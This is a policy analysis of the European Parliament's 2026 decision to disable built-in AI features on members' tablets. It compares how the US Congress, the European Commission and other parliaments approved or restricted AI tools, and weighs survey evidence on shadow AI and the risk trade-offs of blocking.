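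The version on offer could connect to a user's email and stored files, so it could reach more House data than a chatbot that works only with text the user pastes in. The House had evidently decided that this was acceptable under the new terms, although outsiders cannot judge those terms.

Price and the executive branch's rapid adoption of AI also favoured the return of Copilot, and may have led the House to accept some remaining risk. AI companies were offering their services to the US government for $1, and Johnson's office said it was discussing that price with Microsoft. People familiar with the House's operations later told The Washington Post that Congress wanted to keep pace with the executive branch (*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, 2026).

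The House also looked at Apple Intelligence. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) lists it among the tools that went through "reviews and authorizations", along with ChatGPT, Gemini and Adobe's cloud service. The article does not make clear whether the House approved Apple's features, rejected them or allowed only some of them. Knowing the outcome would be useful to the Parliament if its tablets are iPads.

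### What House staff did with the tools

House offices could sign up for Copilot from January 2026, and Microsoft began training staff in February. By August, offices were using about half of the 6,000 licences, and the House had extended the deal, according to The Washington Post. By then the House also allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for official work.

Staff still could not give a chatbot sensitive material such as information about constituents, use it for personnel decisions or let it finalise legislation. An aide could ask for a draft reply to a letter about a medical bill, but had to leave out who wrote the letter.

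Many staff did not know these rules. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff members, and none knew of anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking the rules. One aide had put years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of journalists. A former senior staff member described his office's use of ChatGPT and Claude as "a free-for-all". The interviews do not show how common such behaviour is, but some of it continued after the House had supplied an approved tool.

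House staff may have looked for other tools partly because Copilot in the House refuses to criticise parties or politicians, and such criticism is a large part of a congressional press office's work.

Slow approvals may have had a similar effect. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that security reviews of new technology often take more than a year and that some requests never get a formal answer. The House puts every product through the same process, however small the risk. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and create a faster route for low-risk tools, such as minor updates to programs the House already uses. Tools that need sensitive data would still get a full review. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the use of technology in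 Congress, so she had an interest in faster adoption, but she had also worked for the committee that oversees these services.

### The Senate's narrower approval

In 2023 the US Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it created two levels of approval, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data, Wilson told FedScoop in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. In March 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot became the first tools approved for official Senate data.

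404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate* reproduces the full text of the approval. Every Senate employee could use Copilot Chat and could also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. Copilot Chat would run in Microsoft's government cloud. It would not search email, shared folders or Teams chats on its own, so it would receive only what the user put into the prompt.

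That last limit stops the assistant from gathering context on its own. A Senate aide can still paste in a confidential email, but the assistant does not retrieve years of other correspondence to go with it.

The Senate approved fewer tools than the House, omitting Claude. In September 2026, its offices still could not use the more advanced AI tools at the centre of the debate about regulation, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026). The newsletter Keeping Pace reported in 2026 that no parliamentary institution had formally approved the internal use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

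The Senate has not published its AI policy, and Wilson told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. Staff receive the memos, but outsiders mostly depend on leaks, as they did with the Parliament's email.

### The Commission's GPT@EC

The European Commission built its own platform, GPT@EC, which lets staff use several language models. Some run on the Commission's servers and others in a public cloud. The Parliament's planned EPGenAI Hub has a similar design.

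The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), a record under the EUDPR, is the best public description of how GPT@EC handles data. It documents the Ombudsman's pilot of the tool. The Ombudsman investigates complaints about the EU's administration, so its files can contain complainants' personal details.

Staff log in with their EU account. The platform encrypts the content of their prompts and keeps their exchanges with the model for 90 days. It also logs who uses the encryption keys and checks the traffic to and from the models for abuse. Staff can choose models that run on the Commission's premises, on EU servers it operates, or cloud models that run in European data centres belonging to Microsoft or Amazon. The record allows for data transfers outside the EU only with models that rely on Microsoft's cloud, and mentions safeguards without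 describing them.

The Ombudsman added its own limits. Staff may use GPT@EC to edit drafts, look up basic information and summarise long documents, but not to decide whether a complaint is admissible or which complaint to handle first. They must not enter data about criminal convictions or sensitive subjects such as health.

According to the record, the pilot covers GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, yet staff may use only "in-house" models. The Ombudsman may regard a cloud model as in-house when staff reach it through the Commission's platform. If so, complaint text would still go to Microsoft's servers, and the claim that all information stays "under the control of the European Commission" would refer more to contracts and access rights than to the physical location of the data.

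Even so, the Ombudsman could say which company receives the data, for what purpose, how long it is stored and under what circumstances it might leave the EU. It could take these answers from a service agreement and an impact assessment, which may not exist for a feature built into a tablet.

### How common AI is in parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, brought together officials from 23 parliaments in Rome in May 2026. Its summary of the meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), gives a preliminary survey result that 88% of parliaments now report using AI. That can mean anything from automatic transcription of debates to a chatbot for every member, so the figure does not show how many have faced the same problem as the European Parliament.

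The IPU gives no matching figure for AI policies, but it reports that rules are lagging behind the use of AI and that the least digitally advanced parliaments have almost no rules. The COSAC survey found similar gaps among parliaments in the EU, which are probably better prepared than the world average.

Officials at the meeting described widespread shadow AI, in which staff and members use tools that their parliament has not approved. Some members had bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract that protected the institution's data. The IPU concluded that "prohibition alone rarely works", because people turn to whatever is available when approved tools do not meet their needs. One institution had built approved connections for unofficial tools, so that their requests at least passed through systems it had tested.

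This advice rests on the experience of officials who chose to attend a meeting about putting AI into practice, and the IPU does not report how much shadow AI there was before and after a ban. The interviews from Congress support part of the advice, since staff there used personal accounts. But those staff already had approved tools, so supplying an alternative did not stop the practice.

The officials also identified emails, working documents and files in transit as the hardest data to control, and AI office assistants draw heavily on this material. One concern was that an assistant with access to unpublished committee papers could include parts of them in a text meant for publication, which would break parliamentary rules even if no outside company kept a copy. The IPU suggested labelling documents so that AI tools ignore them, but this method failed in Copilot in early 2026.

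Parliaments that allow outside models also risk losing access to them. Two weeks before the meeting, a provider had switched off a model used by one parliament, which had to find and test a replacement at short notice. The Inter-Parliamentary Union advised parliaments to use commercial models where suitable, apply stricter rules to sensitive data and plan for a loss of access.

### Which restrictions ended

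| Institution and date | Restriction | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, Council and Parliament, February and March 2023 | No TikTok on work devices | Data collection by third parties | The Commission named no conditions for lifting its ban |
| US House, June 2023 | Only ChatGPT Plus, for trials with non-sensitive data | Protecting House data | Four chatbots allowed for official work by August 2026 |
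| US House, March 2024 | Commercial version of Copilot blocked | Data leaking to unapproved cloud services | Pilot of a version with more protections from September 2025 |
| US Senate, 2023 | Three chatbots, for research or non-sensitive data | "Moderate" risk | Three tools approved for Senate data in March 2026 |
| European Ombudsman, 2025 | GPT@EC only for certain tasks, without sensitive categories of data | Protecting personal data and keeping decisions with staff | Still a pilot in November 2025 |

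Both chambers of Congress relaxed their limits on AI after companies began to offer versions of their tools with stronger protections for organisations and the chambers set up procedures for approving them. The House did not simply restore the commercial Copilot it had blocked. Both chambers now let staff do much more with AI than in 2023, but the House still forbids its staff to enter constituents' information.

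TikTok had no comparable way to get back onto Commission devices. The Commission did not tell the company what it would have to change, and a new contract or a different server would not have resolved worries about its Chinese owner.

The Parliament's 2026 measure is closer to the Copilot ban, because the support desk tied it to an unfinished assessment. But the House could wait for Microsoft to sell a separate government version of Copilot, while the maker of the Parliament's tablets may not offer an equivalent for a summariser built into the operating system. If not, the Parliament would have to rely on the device's settings or have its members use a separate platform such as the EPGenAI Hub.

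## Was switching the features off the right response?

Switching the features off was a reasonable emergency measure, but it has become harder to defend the longer it has lasted. In February 2026 the Parliament did not know what data the features sent out, and MEPs could work without them. The best argument against the measure is that an MEP who lost a built-in summariser might turn to a riskier tool on a private phone. Nobody has published figures on how often that happened.

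### The case for the measure

The IT department had to decide before it knew which features were safe. Turning off a harmless feature would inconvenience MEPs only until the department turned it back on. But if a feature left running leaked data, a constituent's diagnosis or a political group's negotiating position could end up on a server where the Parliament had no power to delete it, and changing the settings later would not bring the text back.

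The Parliament might also never learn of such a leak, so the lack of reported harm, which the OECD monitor noted, is weak evidence that the features were safe.

According to Computing, officials also feared that companies could use text from AI assistants to improve their models, and that confidential material might then surface somewhere else. Some companies rule this out and others do not, so the department had to check each feature separately.

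Switching the features off seemed to cause little disruption. They were optional extras, and MEPs kept their email, calendars and documents. MEPs could still open most third-party AI apps. The department could turn the features back on remotely, just as it had turned them off.

This argument has two weak points. It justifies waiting for information only if someone is gathering that information. If the support desk's assessment stalled, the Parliament would be left with a permanent ban that nobody had argued for. The argument also holds only if people who lost the features stopped using AI for those tasks or switched to something no worse.

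### Kilcoyne's criticism and who pays for it

In the main published criticism, *The European Parliament Should Manage Built-In AI, Not Disable It*, Matthew Kilcoyne calls the decision "misguided" and wants the Parliament to reverse it immediately.

Kilcoyne wrote the article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The center's *About the Center* describes its supporters as a mix of companies, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those that gave the foundation more than $10,000 in the past financial year, including Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and Google's parent company Alphabet, any of which may make the features that the Parliament disabled. The list also includes Amazon, Anthropic and Meta.

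Several of the foundation's donors would benefit if public bodies left built-in AI switched on, so Kilcoyne's factual claims need checking. The foundation's donor list does not give donation sizes, and there is no evidence that a donor influenced the article.

### Did the Parliament bypass existing security checks?

Kilcoyne argues that the Parliament should have judged the cloud services with tools the EU already has, such as data processing agreements, security certificates and audits of the provider. The article cites a certification scheme from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which the European Data Protection Board has endorsed and which helps cloud companies show that they comply with the GDPR. Kilcoyne thinks the test should be whether a service meets security benchmarks, "not whether it incorporates AI".

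That principle is sound, and the support desk's email does not contradict it, since the desk did not object to AI in general.

But a certificate would not have answered the desk's question, because it does not show which emails a summariser on a particular tablet adds to a request, or whether the tablet could have done the work itself. It shows only how well a company protects the data on its servers, and even a secure server may receive text that did not need to be sent.

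Checks of this kind also take time, and the department had to decide whether to leave the features on or off until they were finished. "Bypasses" is therefore too strong a word for a measure that the Parliament tied to an assessment. Kilcoyne would have a better case in objecting that the Parliament still has not published the standard a feature must meet before it can return.

### Which everyday tools did MEPs lose?

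Kilcoyne also objects that an order to avoid built-in AI that scans or analyses data would probably unintentionally cover ordinary functions such as proofreading, predictive text and accessibility tools for people with disabilities.

This objection is worded much like the email's advice about AI tools that "scan or analyze content", which The Next Web quoted, but that advice was about private devices. No published account lists predictive text or screen readers among the disabled functions.

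Some collateral damage is likely all the same, because Apple's switch for rewriting, for example, also turns off proofreading.

Losing these features would be more than an inconvenience for some users. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, who described AI as a way to keep up with sighted colleagues. One said it was hard to find an earlier chat message during a meeting while other people waited. The Parliament could make exceptions for people who need a feature because of a disability, but press coverage does not mention any.

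### Do smaller delegations pay the most?

The Parliament's 24 official languages make 552 possible pairs of source and target language. Kilcoyne argues that AI writing and translation tools matter a great deal in such a multilingual institution, and that large party groups can manage without them more easily than small delegations with few staff. In Kilcoyne's view, losing the tools also hurts citizens, because their MEPs answer them more slowly.

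The article gives no figures for this loss. Translation was not on the official's list of disabled functions, and the Parliament had told COSAC that it already used AI tools for translation. MEPs from small and large countries also receive the same allowance for assistants. The argument still has some merit, since Malta's six MEPs have far fewer compatriots to share the reading with than Germany's 96.

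A late 2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations gives a rough idea of how much time AI saves (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*). People who used chatbots for work estimated that they saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Among those whose employers encouraged AI use, the average was 3.3% for legal professionals and 2.9% for office clerks.

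AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the savings today are probably larger. But these figures cover chatbots of every kind, most of which MEPs can still open. Losing only the built-in features must therefore have reduced their savings less than losing all AI would have.

### Will the measure become permanent?

Kilcoyne points out that the Parliament's 2023 TikTok ban is still in force, and warns that the AI restriction could also become a "permanent exclusion". Events so far partly support this warning, since no coverage up to early November had reported that the Parliament had switched any feature back on.

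However, the Parliament has not excluded AI altogether. Kilcoyne feared that other public bodies would follow its example and turn AI off instead of managing it, but the EPGenAI Hub and the planned guidelines for MEPs suggest that the Parliament is also moving, slowly, towards managing it.

### How common is shadow AI?

Kilcoyne's most serious objection is that MEPs and staff will keep using AI, but on personal devices and in third-party apps, a practice known as shadow AI. Kilcoyne argues that the Parliament would thus be "trading a manageable, auditable risk for an invisible one".

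Kilcoyne cites as evidence a survey that the Center for Data Innovation itself commissioned and Google sponsored. The survey, Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), covered 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Of the countries listed in a press release from ITIF (2026), only Germany and France are in the EU.

In the survey, 64% of enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved AI tools said they used personal logins, and 70% had used AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. These percentages do not apply to public servants in general. Public First gives no matching figures for enthusiasts in workplaces with good access, so we can't tell how much difference approved tools make.

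In the same poorly equipped workplaces, however, 33% of the people who used AI in their private lives never used it at work. Only some public servants who are not given a tool find their own.

Other surveys confirm that the practice is widespread:

- *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global survey from 2025 with 48,000 respondents. In it, 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Free public tools were more common than those supplied by employers, at 70% against 42%.
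- Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products to professionals, found in 2026 that 34% of professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Among those working in government the figure was about 27%.
- IBM, which sells security products, reported in 2025 that shadow AI had led to a breach at one organisation in five. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

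Shadow AI may not have caused the extra expense in IBM's cost figure, because an organisation that loses track of its staff's AI tools may have other security problems too. The first two surveys probably understate rule-breaking, because they rely on people to admit to it.

None of these results measures how many people paste confidential documents into unapproved tools. Someone can break an AI policy by uploading a secret file or by failing to label a harmless text. In one well-known case, Samsung employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Samsung banned such tools in 2023 because of that leak, so the ban cannot have caused it.

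### Does blocking drive people to other tools?

Kilcoyne's objection holds only if blocking a feature moves so many people to worse tools that the harm outweighs the benefit of blocking it, and the surveys show only that shadow AI is common.

The closest evidence comes from the Danish survey. About 6% of the workers said that their employer prohibited AI chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that adoption under such bans was roughly one-third of the baseline rate. The question was whether people had used chatbots for work at all, so the answers should include secret use on a private phone. Most people under a ban apparently did not use chatbots for work.

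This is a correlation, and employers that ban chatbots may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Workers also have a reason to hide forbidden use, even in a survey, and some of those who admitted using a chatbot may have done so before the ban. But the finding is consistent with an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports that employer restrictions often held back people who saw potential in the tool.

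The Danish result may also make the Parliament's measure look more effective than it was. The Danish employers had banned chatbots altogether, whereas the Parliament disabled only built-in AI features and left ChatGPT available. MEPs could switch to ChatGPT openly without breaking a ban, so a larger share of the blocked use could have moved to other tools than in Denmark.

A minority will evade even a complete ban. Three of the blind and low-vision professionals had used AI on a personal laptop, and one participant with some responsibility for colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to such use. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite an experiment in which Norwegian students, particularly male students, said they would keep using ChatGPT in hypothetical situations where it was explicitly forbidden.

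When Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day after the ban and fell back over the next three days. During that week, about 9% more Italians than expected used hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor.

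*Beyond Code* (2025) also found that searches for VPNs rose during the ban and returned to earlier levels after it ended. But Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% right after the ban began, which suggests that many of them did not get around it, at least at first. Neither study covered confidential data, and evading a national block takes more effort than using a second phone.

Providing an approved AI tool increases AI use, but does not necessarily reduce shadow AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that 41% of workers had used chatbots for work where the employer had done nothing to promote them, 57% where it only supplied a chatbot, and 93% where it also offered training and encouraged use. They did not measure whether workers gave up their private accounts.

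None of these studies shows that blocking a tool increases the use of unapproved tools by more than it reduces the use of the blocked one. Blocking could still do harm if the unapproved use that replaces the blocked use is much riskier.

### When blocking reduces exposure

A simple calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose that MEPs made 100 requests a week through the built-in features, and that each request carried one unit of risk. After the switch-off, a share *s* of these requests moves to other tools, which are *r* times as risky. The rest disappear. Then:

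exposure after blocking ÷ exposure before = s × r

Blocking reduces the total exposure only if s × r is below 1. All the numbers in these examples are invented:

- If 20% of the requests move to tools three times as risky, 20 requests carry 60 units of risk. Exposure falls by 40%.
- If 50% move to the same tools, 50 requests carry 150 units. Exposure rises by 50%.

If the tools are three times as risky, the break-even point is one-third. That is close to the share of chatbot use that remained under the Danish bans, but the Danish figure comes from other workplaces and a stricter kind of ban, so it cannot show whether the Parliament made the right choice.

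The relative risk, *r*, is just as uncertain. A free chatbot account may store what the user enters, and the Parliament has no contract with the company covering it. But a chatbot user chooses which text to paste, whereas a built-in assistant may add old emails or contacts without being asked. For a careful MEP who pastes only public documents, *r* could be below 1, and blocking the built-in features would then reduce exposure no matter how many requests moved to chatbots.

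The formula also assumes that every blocked request used to leave the device. The support desk said this only of "some" features. If a share *c* of the requests went to the cloud and the tablet handled the others itself, the formula becomes:

exposure after blocking ÷ exposure before = s × r ÷ c

Suppose only half of the 100 requests had gone to the cloud, for a total of 50 units of risk. If 20% of all requests then move to tools three times as risky, the new total is 60 units. Exposure rises by 20%, although the same values of *s* and *r* produced a 40% fall before. The difference arises because people now send an outside company harmless requests that the tablet used to handle itself. Switching off on-device functions along with the rest can therefore increase the exposure that the measure was meant to reduce.

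For the Parliament, nobody has published a measurement of any of these quantities:

- how often MEPs and staff used the built-in features before February;
- what share of those requests left the devices;
- what share moved to other tools afterwards;
- how risky those tools were in comparison.

The IT department could estimate part of this from the managed devices' network records, which might show whether connections to ChatGPT and similar services rose after 16 February. Those records would miss private phones on mobile networks. The Parliament's July figure for daily AI users does not help, because there is no earlier count to compare it with.

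The calculation also counts all requests equally, though leaking one negotiating position may do more damage than leaking a thousand newsletter summaries. If MEPs followed the support desk's advice to keep internal documents away from AI on their private devices, the switch-off could have reduced the serious risk even if many trivial requests moved to ChatGPT, but nobody has reported how many MEPs followed it.

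### What else could the Parliament have done?

The Parliament had at least four alternatives, and most of them would have taken longer than flipping a switch.

| Option | Security | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off all built-in AI features | Ends the unknown transfers, but not the use of other tools | Loss of harmless functions too | Immediate |
| Block only cloud functions | Ends the transfers and gives people less reason to switch tools | Low, apart from new tests after updates | Fast where the device has such a setting |
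| Allow features by sensitivity of document | Depends on the user's judgement | Training, and labels for documents | Quick to announce, slow to make reliable |
| Contracts with audit rights | Limits what the provider may do, and lets the Parliament check | Lawyers and auditors | Many months |
| In-house tool | Strong for models on the Parliament's own servers | Servers and specialist staff | Unfinished in early November |

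**Blocking only cloud functions** would have addressed the support desk's objection most directly. It would have stopped tablets from sending tasks to the cloud that they could handle locally, without pushing users of on-device functions towards ChatGPT. But the department could have done this only on devices with a setting for it. Samsung offers one for its own features, but Apple does not offer one for summaries.

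Rules based on sensitivity are a familiar kind of workplace policy. In its questionnaire about employers' limits on ChatGPT, *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) includes the option of allowing use only up to a certain confidentiality level, such as "Public", "Internal", "Confidential" or "Strictly Confidential". A person pasting a document into a chatbot can follow such a rule. It works less well for an assistant that gathers material by itself, because the user may not know that the request included a confidential email. Automatic labels could help, but they can fail, as they did in Copilot.

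A contract with audit rights could require the provider to state what data it receives, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The Parliament lacked this information in February. The Commission needed 16 months to comply with the EDPS's decision on its use of Microsoft 365, so the Parliament would still have needed an interim measure. A device maker might also refuse to negotiate special terms for a feature it supplies to millions of customers.

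Of the options, an in-house tool protects sensitive text best, as long as the user chooses a model on the Parliament's own servers. It also deals most directly with shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved. The Parliament has not published the cost of its in-house tool, the EPGenAI Hub.

Employers elsewhere often monitor staff use of AI rather than block it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people in organisations that run critical infrastructure. A few of these organisations blocked unapproved AI tools outright, some soon after ChatGPT appeared and others only once they had an approved tool to offer. More monitored traffic to public AI services and talked to the staff using them. For instance, if someone preferred ChatGPT or Claude, the IT team might explain how to turn on some of those models in Copilot.

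Monitoring would make Kilcoyne's "invisible" risk easier to see, though it would not cover private phones. It also suits a parliament less well than a power company, because records of which AI services an opposition MEP uses, and for which files, could reveal the MEP's political work to the administration.

These options can be used in sequence, and the best sequence would probably have started with switching the features off, as the Parliament did. The department could then have restored the functions that its tests showed to run locally, and offered an approved tool for the rest within weeks. Some AI tools were already available to MEPs and staff in early 2026, but the new platform was still unfinished in November. This long delay is the weakest part of the response, because it gave people months to get used to other tools.

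### Where the two sides really differ

The support desk and Kilcoyne both want someone to examine the services, and neither claims that AI is too dangerous for parliamentary work. They disagree about whether the features should be on or off during the examination.

MEPs as a body have not settled whether switching the features off was right. In their November resolution, they were more welcoming to AI than the switch-off suggests, but they favored European tools, which is hardly a request to restore features from American or Korean device makers.

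Much of the disagreement is about facts that someone could check. If few people moved to other tools, or moved only harmless tasks, the switch-off made the Parliament's data safer, but if many began pasting internal documents into private chatbot accounts, Kilcoyne is right that it made matters worse. The two sides also make different assumptions about what people can learn from a provider's certificates. The department could test these assumptions by comparing the documents for one feature with the data a tablet actually sends.

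The length of the assessment also matters. An MEP loses little by going a few weeks without a summariser, and the department could reasonably ask for that much time to trace the data. After nine months the lost hours have added up, and the benefit of waiting depends on what the department has learned. If it now knows which functions run on the devices, it has no security reason to keep those switched off. If it still does not know, it should explain why.
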